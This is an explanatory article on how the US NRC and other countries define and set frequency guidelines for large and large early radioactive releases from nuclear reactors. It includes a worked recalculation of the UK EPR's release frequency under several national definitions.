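A release frequency doesn't depend on when a core counts as damaged, but it does depend on what "large" and "early" mean. US regulators have never defined "large" as a quantity of radioactive material, and whether a release is early depends on how quickly people near the plant can evacuate. Operating plants report large early release frequency (LERF), while vendors of new designs report large release frequency (LRF). LERF should be lower than LRF because every large early release is also a large release, yet the NRC's guideline for LERF is ten times higher than its guideline for LRF.

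| Measure | NRC's figure | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Operating plants and new designs |
| LRF | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | New designs, until the plant loads fuel |
| LERF | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Operating plants |
| Risk of prompt death, average person within 1 mile | 5×10⁻⁷ per year | The health objective behind LERF |
| Risk of death from cancer, average person within 10 miles | 2×10⁻⁶ per year | The health objective behind CDF |

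### The 1986 policy and its undefined word

The figure of one in a million is older than the term "large release". According to NRC's history of the safety goals, Atomic Energy Commission staff suggested it in 1973 as a ceiling on the frequency of accidents that exceeded the doses in the siting rules, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. Without treatment, roughly half of people die after about 400 rem to the whole body in a short time.) In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency for accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Those accidents would be much more severe than the ones in the 1973 proposal, since nobody would die promptly from 25 rem.

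In April 1986 the committee recommended that the chance of "a very large release" should be below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. In its policy statement that August, the Commission kept the number but dropped "very", saying that the overall mean frequency of a large release should be below one in a million per year of reactor operation. It proposed this as a general performance guideline for the staff to examine and did not define "large".

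The same statement was much more exact about harm, for which it set quantitative health objectives. For the average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If nobody lives that close, analysts assume that somebody does. The 0.1 per cent figure also applies to the risk of death from cancer among the population within ten miles. The guideline on large releases was supposed to be easier for engineers to check, but they first had to know which releases to count.

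### Attempts to define a large release

In 1989 the staff proposed defining a large release as "a release that has a potential for causing an offsite early fatality". Because this definition depended on the release's effect, what counted as large would have varied from site to site. In June 1990 the Commission asked for a definition based only on the release, not the site, as the committee had suggested.

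An NRC staff paper lists several candidate definitions of a large release: a dose of 25 rem to a person at the site boundary, a much higher dose that would kill that person, and a percentage of the radioactive material in the core. A dose at the boundary varies with the weather and the boundary's distance from the reactor. A percentage of the core avoids that problem, but one per cent of a large reactor's inventory is a much bigger release than one per cent of a small reactor's.

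Later in 1990 the staff proposed a compromise that would define a release as large if it equalled or exceeded an amount that could cause one or more prompt deaths at a representative site. The Commission agreed in 1991, and the staff began calculating the amount, which was still undetermined.

In May 1993 the staff reported in SECY-93-138 that the attempt to define a large release could not succeed, because with the frequency fixed at 10⁻⁶, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1990 the Commission had thought the difference was within one order of magnitude.

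Some arithmetic helps to explain the result. Let *F* be the frequency of large releases and *P* the probability that the average person within a mile dies promptly if one happens. The risk to that person is then:

risk of prompt death = F × P

The objective is 5×10⁻⁷ per year, so with *F* at 10⁻⁶ a plant meets it if *P* is 0.5 or less. A release just big enough to kill one person has a far smaller *P*. If 1,000 people live within a mile and one of them dies, for example, *P* is 0.001 and the risk is 10⁻⁹ per year, 1/500 of the objective. Raising the threshold narrows the gap, because bigger releases kill a larger share of the people nearby. But the wind carries a release over only part of the surrounding area, and some residents will have left, so the average *P* is unlikely to come near 0.5.

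This arithmetic gives "several orders of magnitude" only if *P* is below about one in a thousand. Such a low *P* is plausible for releases just above the threshold of causing a death, which the 1990 wording described. It is less plausible for a containment that breaks open while people are still at home, so the staff's phrase "any definition" seems too broad.

The Advisory Committee supported stopping, arguing in its letter of April 1993 that a definition consistent with the health objectives would be redundant and that any other definition would in effect replace them. It had asked earlier that stand-in measures be simple and not so conservative that they amounted to a new policy. It preferred a CDF of at most 10⁻⁴ and a conditional containment failure probability (the chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged) of at most 0.1. A plant at both limits would have a containment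 failure frequency of 10⁻⁵, ten times the 1986 guideline for large releases.

The Commission ended the work on 10 June 1993 and left the policy statement as it was.

### The 1995 and 1997 definitions of a large early release

By the mid-1990s most operators had carried out a PRA, because NRC had asked every plant in 1988 to look for weaknesses in severe accidents. They wanted to use the results to justify changes in maintenance, testing and equipment, and for that they needed a release measure they could calculate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) supplied one in August 1995, in its *PSA Applications Guide*, which introduced the term "large early release frequency". A release counted as large and early in either of two cases:

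- The containment fails before the molten fuel breaches the reactor vessel or within 4 hours afterwards. The opening is big enough to let out the containment's contents within 1 hour, and the path is unscrubbed.
- The core is damaged and an unscrubbed path bypasses the containment.

"Unscrubbed" means that the escaping gas does not first pass through water or a filter that would remove much of the radioactive material. An analyst can apply EPRI's tests with a model of the plant alone, because they use the size of the hole as a proxy for "large" and a 4-hour limit as a proxy for "early", without considering doses, towns or roads. But a bypass has no time limit, so a steam generator tube that begins to leak radioactive material a day into an accident would still count.

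NRC staff adopted the term in a June 1997 draft of what became Regulatory Guide 1.174, the main American guidance on using PRA results to justify changes to a plant's licence. They defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release from containment "before effective evacuation of the ...", with a potential for prompt health effects. This definition omits EPRI's measurements, so the analyst has to decide what is significant, estimate how long nearby residents need to leave, and judge whether anybody could receive a dose high enough to cause prompt harm.

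The effect on a reported LERF can be large. The plant and all the numbers below are invented. Times run from the evacuation order to the start of the release.

| Invented release group | Frequency per reactor-year | EPRI 1995 | NRC 1997, evacuation takes 3 hours | NRC 1997, evacuation takes 8 hours | Large at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment breaks as fuel melts through the vessel, 2 hours | 4×10⁻⁷ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
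| Unscrubbed leak through a steam generator tube, 5 hours | 1×10⁻⁶ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Containment breaks 6 hours after vessel breach, 7 hours | 6×10⁻⁷ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Containment slowly overpressurises and breaks, 40 hours | 5×10⁻⁶ | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Reported frequency** | | **1.4×10⁻⁶** | **4×10⁻⁷** | **2.0×10⁻⁶** | **7.0×10⁻⁶** |

This reactor's LERF would be five times as high at a site that takes eight hours to evacuate as at one that takes three, even with no change to the plant. EPRI's rules give a LERF between those two. All three LERFs are well below 10⁻⁵, but the frequency of all large releases is seven times the 1986 guideline.

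Evacuation time can also vary between accidents at one site. A strong earthquake may damage bridges as well as the core, which slows evacuation. An analyst who allows for this will count some releases as early that would have been late after an equipment failure with the bridges intact. Using the normal evacuation time for every accident would give a lower LERF for the same site.

A reported LERF also depends on how much of a Level 2 analysis was done to produce it. *Simplified approach for estimating large early release frequency*, by researchers at Brookhaven and Sandia national laboratories, describes a shortcut for estimating LERF and the change in LERF from a proposed modification. An operator who uses such a method and one who models each release in detail could both report a "LERF" in good faith, yet get different values for similar plants.

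### From the prompt-death objective to a LERF of 10⁻⁵

The staff chose the LERF guideline by working backwards from the objective for prompt deaths. The risk of accidental death that NRC uses for this purpose is about 5×10⁻⁴ per year, or one in 2,000. The objective allows reactor accidents to add 0.1 per cent of that:

5×10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5×10⁻⁷ per year

If large early releases cause essentially all the prompt deaths, the frequency a plant may have is this allowance divided by *P*, the average neighbour's chance of dying promptly in such a release:

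LERF ≤ 5×10⁻⁷ / P

A *P* of 0.05 gives a LERF of 10⁻⁵. The guideline therefore provides the intended protection as long as the average person within a mile has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of being killed by such a release. A *P* of 0.5 would have given a limit of 10⁻⁶, the figure from 1986, and a *P* of 0.005 would have given 10⁻⁴.

The staff said they had estimated the guideline from existing PRA results, as the value needed to meet the objective "without undue conservatism". They did not work out *P* separately for every plant. Donald Dube of NRC's Office of New Reactors later told the Advisory Committee that the supporting calculations assumed sites with typical population densities and weather. A plant at an unusual site could therefore have a LERF equal to the guideline and still miss the objective. If its *P* were 0.1, a LERF of 10⁻⁵ would produce twice the allowed risk. Conversely,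 the highest LERF in the American estimates that Siu and colleagues collected, about 3×10⁻⁵, is three times the guideline, but that plant would still meet the objective if its *P* were below about 0.017.

A similar calculation relates CDF to the cancer objective. Dividing the objective, 2×10⁻⁶, by the CDF guideline, 10⁻⁴, gives 0.02. So even if every damaged core led to a release, a plant at the guideline would exceed the objective only if the average person within ten miles had more than a 2 per cent chance of dying from the resulting cancer.

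Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies the two guidelines mainly to changes that operators propose. The staff look at the increase in each frequency and at the total.

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change, unless the total may be well above 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
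| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider the change |

The 10⁻⁷ threshold is one per cent of the LERF guideline, and NRC (1997) told the Commission that management would give closer attention to any change that crossed it. Because the table uses absolute frequencies, the choice of definition can determine the outcome. In the invented example, an operator whose modification doubled the frequency of the 5-hour tube leak would report an increase in LERF of 10⁻⁶ at the site with slow evacuation and no increase at the other site.

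The mismatch with the 1986 figure came up again in April 2009, when the Advisory Committee discussed risk measures for new reactors. According to the transcript, NRC's *561st Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2009), committee member George Apostolakis asked how LERF could have a guideline of 10⁻⁵ if it was a subset of LRF, whose guideline was 10⁻⁶. Dube agreed that it should be a subset if everyone used "large" consistently, but said it might not be. Doug True, from the consultancy ERIN, said "it depends how you define it". The Commission had announced 10⁻⁶ as a target before anyone knew which releases it covered, whereas the staff calculated 10⁻⁵ for releases early enough to kill people.

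### Why new designs still report LRF

LERF was not yet a regulatory measure when vendors were bringing new designs to NRC in the early 1990s. The Commission told the staff to judge the designs by a CDF below 10⁻⁴, an LRF below 10⁻⁶ and a conditional containment failure probability of about 0.1. It also expected the containment to hold for roughly 24 hours after core damage began in the more likely severe accidents. The Commission rejected the stricter CDF of 10⁻⁵ that the staff had wanted. Operating plants moved to LERF a few years later, but the instructions for new designs stayed the same. Dube described the requirement to the committee as a large release frequency, "however one wants to define 'large'".

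Keeping LRF at the design stage is also practical, because a vendor can have a design certified before anybody has chosen a site. There may then be no local roads or residents from which to estimate an evacuation time.

Vendors had to set their own thresholds because "large release" had not been defined. In the design documents for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), General Electric said it had not tried to define the term. It picked a dose threshold that it considered much less than large, and argued that a design that kept releases above this threshold rare enough must also meet the goal for large ones. EPRI's requirements for future water-cooled reactors took a similar approach, with a limit of 25 rem at an assumed site boundary half a mile away for events more frequent than 10⁻⁶.

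General Electric's reasoning is sound for showing that a design meets the goal, but the resulting frequency is a poor basis for comparing designs. The low threshold includes releases that could not cause a prompt death, so the frequency is an upper limit on the LRF under a stricter definition of "large". Another vendor might count every accident in which the containment fails. That count would include some accidents that would give a person at the fence less than 25 rem and leave out leaks from an intact containment that would give more. The two designs could then rank in the opposite order from their ranking under a common definition.

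In 2009 the staff had a more pressing concern about new reactors. Apostolakis noted that vendors were reporting CDFs of around 10⁻⁷ and asked whether the rules for operating plants still made sense. If a new plant had a LERF of 10⁻⁸, a modification that raised it tenfold would add 9×10⁻⁸, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 puts in its lowest band. The owner could give up most of the design's advantage with one modification, and more with later ones. After public meetings and a formal paper, the Commission decided in March 2011 to keep the existing framework.

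In October 2012 NRC also decided that a new plant should change from LRF to LERF at or before it first loads fuel, after which NRC no longer uses LRF or the conditional containment failure probability for that plant. The plant's reported release frequency can therefore fall as it opens, simply because late releases no longer count.

A new design's LRF can sometimes still be compared with an old plant's LERF. At a given plant, with a given threshold for "large", LRF is never smaller than LERF because it also counts late releases. If a new design's LRF is below an old plant's LERF, and the vendor's threshold is no higher than the old plant's, the new design has the lower frequency of large early releases. If its LRF is higher, the comparison is inconclusive until someone separates the late releases from the early ones.

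### Whether LERF is enough

One reason to rely on LERF is that, according to EPRI, calculating CDF and LERF is simpler and less expensive than a Level 3 analysis. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, added that LERF avoids the uncertainties of a Level 3 analysis and depends on activities that the operator controls. The point about control is only partly right, because LERF as NRC defines it also depends on the evacuation of nearby towns, which is largely the job of state and local governments.

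Defenders can also point out that NRC always uses LERF together with CDF, which covers late releases too. For deaths, this is a good answer to the complaint that LERF leaves out late releases, because the margin for cancer is wide.

A late release can still contaminate farms and towns, and neither health objective accounts for that loss. The staff acknowledged in 1997 that land contamination could be a major effect of an accident, and cited Chernobyl. Travers noted that after a large release much of the population's dose comes from contaminated ground and food rather than from breathing the passing cloud. He nevertheless advised against a goal for land contamination because most PRAs had not calculated it, the tools for predicting it far from the plant had significant weaknesses, and the results depended heavily on the dose at which authorities would order people to move away. He suggested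 a general statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment.

In the same paper Travers recommended replacing the 10⁻⁶ guideline in the policy statement with a LERF of 10⁻⁵. Few people at a public workshop in November 1999 had wanted the statement revised. Industry representatives thought that making the stand-in measures fundamental goals would create a new and much more conservative policy. A representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen feared that NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. The Commission agreed in 2000 to adopt CDF and LERF, but a year later it rejected the rewritten statement and asked for a more thorough revision later.

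Because of that history, Apostolakis also objected in 2009 that research reports seemed to have relaxed the Commission's official policy figure of 10⁻⁶ without a formal decision. He did not dispute the value of 10⁻⁵. Charles Ader of the Office of New Reactors replied that a staff paper sent to the Commission with the draft guide had given 10⁻⁵ and described it as consistent with the older figure. The staff had argued in the 1990s that closer scrutiny of plants with LERFs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ would respect the intent of the 1986 guideline. Ader's reply addresses who approved the number, but the policy statement and the regulatory guide set different figures for overlapping groups of accidents.

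The accident at Fukushima, which killed nobody through acute radiation but displaced many thousands of people, reopened the question of how regulation should treat contaminated land. In 2012 the staff offered the Commission three options: change nothing, improve the guidance on counting economic losses, or explore a wider change that might include a policy on off-site property damage. Most of the Advisory Committee favoured exploring the wider change, but three members preferred improving the guidance. In March 2013 the Commission chose to improve the guidance, and wrote that economic consequences should not be "equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection of health and safety. Analysts now consider contaminated land when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposed requirement, but no American frequency guideline limits land contamination.

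The Commission also received a paper that month, SECY-13-0029, on the history of LRF. NRC's *Evaluate and Develop Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2013) describes the paper as covering the pros and cons of requiring LRF at all operating reactors, possibly in addition to LERF. Of the two measures, only LERF still applies to operating plants. It leaves out the frequency of late releases, which a reader would need to know how often a plant might make the surrounding area uninhabitable. In the invented example, that frequency was 5×10⁻⁶, more than twice the highest LERF.

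### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's August 2025 history of the safety goals records no change to the policy statement since 1986. Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in January 2018, also appears to be current.

The regulations around them are changing quickly. A May 2025 executive order directed NRC to revise its rules wholesale. NRC's 2026 proposal in response, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists no amendment to the safety goals or the guide among its major provisions. Some of the provisions could still affect LERF. NRC proposes more flexible emergency planning, and it would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of risks and benefits to society justified it. Either change could lengthen evacuations, and under the 1997 definition a longer evacuation makes some late releases count as early.

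In June 2026, the NRC also issued Regulatory Guide 1.261 alongside the old guide, in which it accepts a risk-based method for evaluating changes to a plant of any reactor type (NRC, 2026). Operators may use this method in place of the criteria in section 50.59, the rule on which changes they can make without first asking the NRC.

Plants licensed under Part 53 may use risk measures other than LRF and LERF. The 2026 proposal would amend Part 53 as an existing rule, so NRC has evidently adopted it since the 2024 draft. That draft required applicants to have a comprehensive risk metric but let them choose their own. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) described this requirement as a departure from NRC's earlier practice of using risk measures to inform decisions without formally requiring them. In August 2026 NRC requested comments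 by 21 September on a draft guide to such metrics, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). If the final guide accepts measures other than LRF and LERF, a third group of American plants will report release risk in different terms from both the operating reactors and the certified designs.

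## Comparing other countries' definitions and recalculating one plant under them

American regulators gave up on defining a large release as a quantity of radioactive material, but several other countries define it that way. Many of them use the same frequency, 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. That figure can mean different things, because one country may apply it to any release above a fixed size, another only to early releases, and a third to releases described only in words.

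The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) surveys regulators about how they use PSA roughly every five years. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarise the latest survey, which drew on more than twenty organisations and describes practice as of 2024. They see strong convergence between countries, typically on 10⁻⁵ per year for core damage and 10⁻⁶ per year for large releases. Countries agree much less on which releases to count.

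### Criteria in ten countries and at the IAEA

| Country or body | Releases counted | Time limit | Frequency per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137, or any that requires long-term relocation | None | 10⁻⁶ | Objective for new plants; operators also use it as an objective for existing ones |
| Canada, "small release" | Over 1,000 TBq of iodine-131, or any that requires temporary evacuation | None | 10⁻⁵ | Objective for new plants; operators' limit for existing ones |
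| Finland | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137 | None | 5×10⁻⁷ | Limit for new plants, objective for existing ones |
| Finland | Early loss of containment in a severe accident | About 4–5 hours from the start | "Small contribution" to CDF | Limit for new plants, objective for older ones |
| France | "Unacceptable consequences", undefined | None given | "Negligible" | Objective for new plants |
| Hungary | Large or early releases, defined in words | None given | 10⁻⁵ existing, 10⁻⁶ new | Limits |
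| Japan | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137 | None given | 10⁻⁶ | Objective |
| Japan | Containment failure of any size | None given | 10⁻⁵ | Objective |
| Korea | Large early releases | "Early", undefined | 10⁻⁵ existing, 10⁻⁶ new | Objectives |
| Korea | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137 | None given | 10⁻⁶ | Objective for all plants |
| Netherlands | Large early releases | "Early", undefined | Practically eliminated | Limit for new plants |
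| Sweden | Over 0.1% of the core inventory | None | 10⁻⁷ | Operators' own objective |
| Switzerland | Large early releases | "Early", undefined | 10⁻⁶ | Objective for existing plants |
| United Kingdom | None; the targets cover doses and deaths | – | – | Targets |
| IAEA | Large releases that require a short-term response off site | None in hours | 10⁻⁵ existing (implied); large early releases practically eliminated for new | Target |

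To call an accident "practically eliminated", a designer must show that it is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Readers cannot compare a reported frequency with this standard.

The IAEA entry comes from INSAG-12, a 1999 report by the agency's safety advisory group. The group set a core damage target of 10⁻⁴ for existing plants and expected accident management to make large releases at least ten times rarer. For new plants, it gave no release figure and asked instead that such releases be practically eliminated. Some companies have still divided the core damage goal for new plants, 10⁻⁵, by ten to get a release goal of 10⁻⁶.

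Gordon and colleagues' table contains errors. Its row for Canadian large releases gives temporary evacuation as the alternative to the caesium threshold, but the footnote gives long-term relocation, which must be right because temporary evacuation already defines the small release. The British dose bands run up to more than 1,000 sieverts (one sievert is 100 rem), which is 250 times the dose that kills about half of people without treatment. The same bands are in millisieverts in EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report that the French power company and the reactor vendor submitted for British approval of their EPR design.

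*Status and Experience with the Technical Basis and Use of Probabilistic Risk* (Hessel, Holmberg and colleagues, 2010), which reports on an earlier NEA questionnaire, makes a similar mistake. It lists the American guideline of 10⁻⁶ for new designs under LERF, although the guideline applies to LRF. Anyone whose decision depends on one of these entries should look up the regulation itself. The survey summary gives neither a size nor a time for the Swiss and Korean LERFs, so checking the regulations is unavoidable there.

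### 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137

Four of the ten countries use this threshold, which is less than a hundredth of the Fukushima release. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, trace it to 0.1 per cent of the caesium-137 in the core of a reactor with 1,800 megawatts of thermal power. The Finnish government used it to implement a broader aim that a severe accident should cause neither acute harm to people nearby nor long-term restrictions on "extensive areas of land and water". Finland also required that, from three months after the accident, fallout from other substances be no more hazardous than 100 TBq of caesium.

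The threshold is therefore mainly about contaminated land, whereas the American LERF is a proxy for prompt deaths. Kim and Kim tested both effects with RASCAL, the NRC's code for estimating doses in an emergency. They simulated a leak of 25,000 TBq of radioactive material, including 100 TBq of caesium-137, from a plant with an electrical output of 1,400 megawatts. In the simulation, nobody received a bone marrow dose above 100 rad, roughly where radiation sickness begins. In most places, the four-day dose from contaminated ground stayed below 10 millisieverts, the level at which American guidance starts to recommend sheltering or evacuation. With ten times as much caesium, several areas exceeded that level.

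The simulation is good evidence that a release of this size would cause no prompt deaths. It is weaker evidence about relocation, because permanent relocation depends on doses over years and Kim and Kim counted only four days of dose. They also assumed average wind and no rain, and rain can wash a lot of caesium onto a small area.

A release of 100 TBq spread evenly over 100 square kilometres would leave 1,000 kilobecquerels per square metre. Some have argued that this fallout would be small, but Ukraine made resettlement obligatory above 555 after Chernobyl, according to the zones reproduced in *Feedback on the use of risk metrics for level 2 PSAs* (Kioseyian, Guigueno and Raimond, 2018). Over 1,000 square kilometres, the same release would leave 100 kilobecquerels per square metre, a level at which the Chernobyl rules required only monitoring. So 100 TBq may or may not force people to move,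 depending on where it falls. Canada allows for this by also counting smaller releases that require relocation. If 60 TBq came down in a rainstorm on a town, it could count as a large release in Canada but not in Finland.

Korea uses the caesium threshold alongside LERF. Existing Korean plants have a frequency objective of 10⁻⁵ for large early releases and 10⁻⁶ for caesium releases above 100 TBq at any time. If a release has to exceed 100 TBq to kill people promptly, as the simulation suggests, an existing plant that meets the caesium objective has a LERF below 10⁻⁶, so the LERF objective adds no further constraint.

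### Fractions of the core

Sweden's regulator sets no numerical criteria and requires operators to choose and justify their own. The operators count releases above 0.1 per cent of the core inventory. The 100 TBq figure has a similar origin, but the two thresholds differ when the core is larger or smaller than 1,800 megawatts.

A release limit stated as a fraction must also specify the substance it applies to. In EDF and AREVA's analysis, the EPR leaks between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent of its xenon and krypton after core damage even if the containment stays intact. If the Swedish criterion covered these gases, every core damage accident at that reactor would count as a large release. The criterion makes sense for caesium and other substances that mostly stay inside the containment.

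Czech operators count a release as large and early if more than 1 per cent of the caesium-137 escapes within 10 hours of fuel damage. Their objective for existing plants is 10⁻⁵.

### Doses, deaths and evacuation

British regulators give two figures for each kind of harm but set no criterion for releases. New facilities should at least meet the first figure, the Basic Safety Level. Below the second, the Basic Safety Objective, the regulator will generally not spend effort seeking improvements. The figures are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per year for the risk of death to a person off site, and 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per year for an accident that kills 100 people.

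The Dutch limit on group risk is 10⁻³/n² per year for an accident that kills *n* people, when *n* is above 10. For 100 deaths that gives 10⁻⁷ per year, the same as the British objective. But the Dutch limit is easier to meet, because it counts only deaths from acute radiation effects, and the British objective also counts cancer deaths years later.

Some definitions of a large release depend on whether people would have to evacuate, which varies with national rules. French authorities plan to evacuate people at 50 millisieverts and to shelter them at 10. American guidance gives a range of 10 to 50 for either action. A village facing a dose of 30 millisieverts might therefore be evacuated under the American guidance, but the French plan would call for sheltering.

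The estimated dose also depends on the person and the weather that the analyst assumes. IRSN, the institute that advised France's nuclear regulator, calculates the dose to a one-year-old child directly downwind, in a light wind that disperses the plume slowly. Kioseyian and colleagues at IRSN explain that the institute used to report only becquerels and the ways the containment could fail. Its analysts found it hard to argue for plant improvements from those results, so they added doses and caesium on the ground. The additions make French results more informative, but the doses need to be reported with the assumptions about the child and the wind.

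### Containment failure

Japan's objective of 10⁻⁵ for containment failure covers everything from small leaks to a large early break. Japan derived it with a calculation like the American one for LERF. The aim was to keep each neighbour's risk of death from an accident below about 10⁻⁶ per year. Japanese analysts found that the average chance of death after a large release was below 0.1, and 10⁻⁶ divided by 0.1 is 10⁻⁵. Hessel and colleagues report that Japan preferred this measure to LERF because it is stricter at the same value. It also does not depend on how much material escapes or how well an evacuation goes, which are both hard to estimate.

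This simple definition counts a containment that cracks slightly after four days the same as one that bursts in the first hours. Japan's regulator later added the caesium objective, which takes the size of the release into account.

### Time limits and cut-offs

In the 2010 survey, some regulators counted only releases within a set time, generally 24 hours, and others set no limit. Canada, Finland and Sweden set none because their criteria are about contaminated land, and caesium released on the fourth day does as much damage to farmland as caesium released on the first. Hessel and colleagues suggested that analysts go back to PSAs made under a cut-off and check whether those PSAs covered slow accidents at all.

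A 24-hour cut-off is easy to miss because even a frequency published as an LRF can have one. The cut-off excludes slow accidents, such as those in which rising pressure breaks the containment after two or three days.

The meaning of "early" varies too. In Finland it is roughly the first four or five hours after the accident starts. Czech operators count ten hours from fuel damage, which may itself occur hours into the accident. EDF and AREVA counted any large release up to and including reactor vessel failure as early, and considered this cautious.

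### Limits and objectives

Hessel and colleagues found that most organisations treated their criteria as targets. If an existing plant exceeded one, the usual response was to find out why and look for a remedy. The regulators who answered the question about new plants all said they would not grant an operating licence to one that did not meet the criterion.

Many countries set a frequency for new plants ten times lower than for existing ones. Finland instead uses the same number for both, as a limit for new plants and an objective for existing ones. A release frequency of 8×10⁻⁷ would exceed the limit at a new Finnish plant and miss the objective at an existing one, but it would meet Japan's objective.

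### One plant under several definitions

Applying different countries' definitions to the same plant shows how much the definitions matter. The EPR is a large pressurised-water reactor with 4,500 megawatts of thermal power. EDF and AREVA published the frequency, caesium release and starting time for each of its release categories. The table groups these categories and covers accidents at power, during shutdown and in the used-fuel pool.

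| UK EPR release group | Frequency per year | Caesium-137 released (TBq) | Release starts (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment intact | 6.33×10⁻⁷ | 0.04–0.5 | 4–5 |
| Late rupture, sprays working | 1.3×10⁻⁹ | 13 | 60–85 |
| Late rupture, no sprays, debris under water | 3.29×10⁻⁸ | 32 | 85 |
| Late rupture without water on the debris, or melt-through of the base | 7×10⁻¹⁰ | 191 | 60–216 |
| Containment not sealed off | 8.2×10⁻⁹ | 1,120–46,800 | 3–5 |
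| Early rupture | 1.72×10⁻⁸ | 4,830–19,200 | 3.5–4 |
| Rupture soon after the vessel fails | 2.4×10⁻⁹ | 1,570–5,120 | 7–8 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 9.2×10⁻⁹ | 2,030–40,600 | 3 |
| Leak into a system outside the containment | 3.8×10⁻⁹ | 438,000 | 2 or 7 |
| Fuel pool accident | 2.6×10⁻⁹ | 1,780,000 | 8 |

EDF and AREVA used 100 TBq as their threshold and reported an LRF of 7.69×10⁻⁸. That total includes the group for late rupture without sprays, although their table lists its release as 32 TBq. This group accounts for 43 per cent of the LRF, and without it the figure is 4.40×10⁻⁸.

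The discrepancy may come from the chemistry of caesium, which escapes from the fuel partly as caesium iodide and partly as caesium hydroxide. In this accident the plant releases 0.041 per cent of the iodide and 0.007 per cent of the hydroxide, while the 100 TBq threshold is 0.021 per cent of the core's caesium. The published becquerels match the hydroxide fraction, but the list of large releases is what an analyst would get by comparing the iodide fraction with the threshold. A used core holds roughly ten caesium atoms for every iodine atom, so most of the caesium cannot be in the iodide, and weighting the two fractions accordingly gives a total of about 50 TBq. The lower LRF therefore fits the 100 TBq definition better. A cautious analyst might still include the group in the LRF, since calculated releases can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

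Applying the other definitions gives the following frequencies.

| Definition applied to the UK EPR | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 TBq of iodine-131 (Canada's small release) | 7.8×10⁻⁸ |
| Over 100 TBq of caesium-137, as EDF and AREVA count it | 7.7×10⁻⁸ |
| Any failure or bypass of the containment (Japan) | 7.6×10⁻⁸ |
| Over 100 TBq of caesium-137, using the published releases | 4.4×10⁻⁸ |
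| Over 0.1% of the core's caesium-137 (Sweden) | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Over 100 TBq of caesium-137, starting within 24 hours | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Over 100 TBq, by the time the vessel fails (EDF and AREVA's LERF) | 4.1×10⁻⁸ |
| Over 100 TBq, starting within 5 hours | 3.8×10⁻⁸ |
| Over 1% of the core's caesium-137 within 10 hours of fuel damage (Czech operators) | 3.1×10⁻⁸ |

The Canadian row leaves out the alternative test of whether evacuation is needed, because that requires a dose calculation. The Czech row assumes that the slowest release in the count passes 1 per cent in time; without that release, the figure is 3.0×10⁻⁸. The fuel pool adds a small uncertainty to the timed rows. EDF and AREVA treated it as a very late release when they calculated LERF, but their off-site dose analysis started the release at 7.8 hours, a time taken from the computer run for another accident.

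The highest frequency is 2.5 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from whether the definition includes the late rupture without sprays. Once that group is excluded, time limits make little difference, because all the other sizeable releases begin either within eight hours or, rarely, after 60 hours. Size thresholds of 200 and 1,000 TBq give the same frequency, because no group's release is between 191 and 1,120 TBq. The frequency drops much further only at a threshold of 10,000 TBq, to 2.0×10⁻⁸.

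All these figures are below 10⁻⁷, the strictest number in the table of national criteria, so the EPR meets every numerical criterion there under any of these definitions. Comparisons with other designs are less reliable. If a competitor reported an LRF of 6×10⁻⁸ with a correct 100 TBq threshold, it would look better than the EPR's published 7.7×10⁻⁸ but worse than the recalculated 4.4×10⁻⁸.

The uncertainty in the model is larger than the effect of the definitions. EDF and AREVA put the 5th percentile of their LRF at 1.8×10⁻⁸ and the 95th at 1.4×10⁻⁷, nearly eight times higher. Matching the definitions is still worthwhile, because readers can correct for differences in definition but not for the uncertainty.

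None of these definitions depends on how far a release exceeds the threshold. The fuel pool accident makes up only 3 per cent of the published LRF, but the analysts assumed that all of the pool's caesium escapes, about 20 times what Chernobyl released. When they multiplied each frequency by the size of the release, the pool accounted for 86 per cent of the plant's expected caesium release.

### A plant with a filtered vent

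The EPR has few releases close to the threshold, but other plants may have many. Some plants have a filtered vent, which lets operators relieve pressure in the containment through a filter that holds back most of the caesium. The plant below is invented and has 300,000 TBq of caesium-137 in its core.

| Invented release | Frequency per reactor-year | Share of caesium released | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Release starts (hours) |
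|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment bypass | 2×10⁻⁷ | 10% | 30,000 | 3 |
| Late containment failure | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1% | 3,000 | 40 |
| Filtered vent | 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 30 | 30 |
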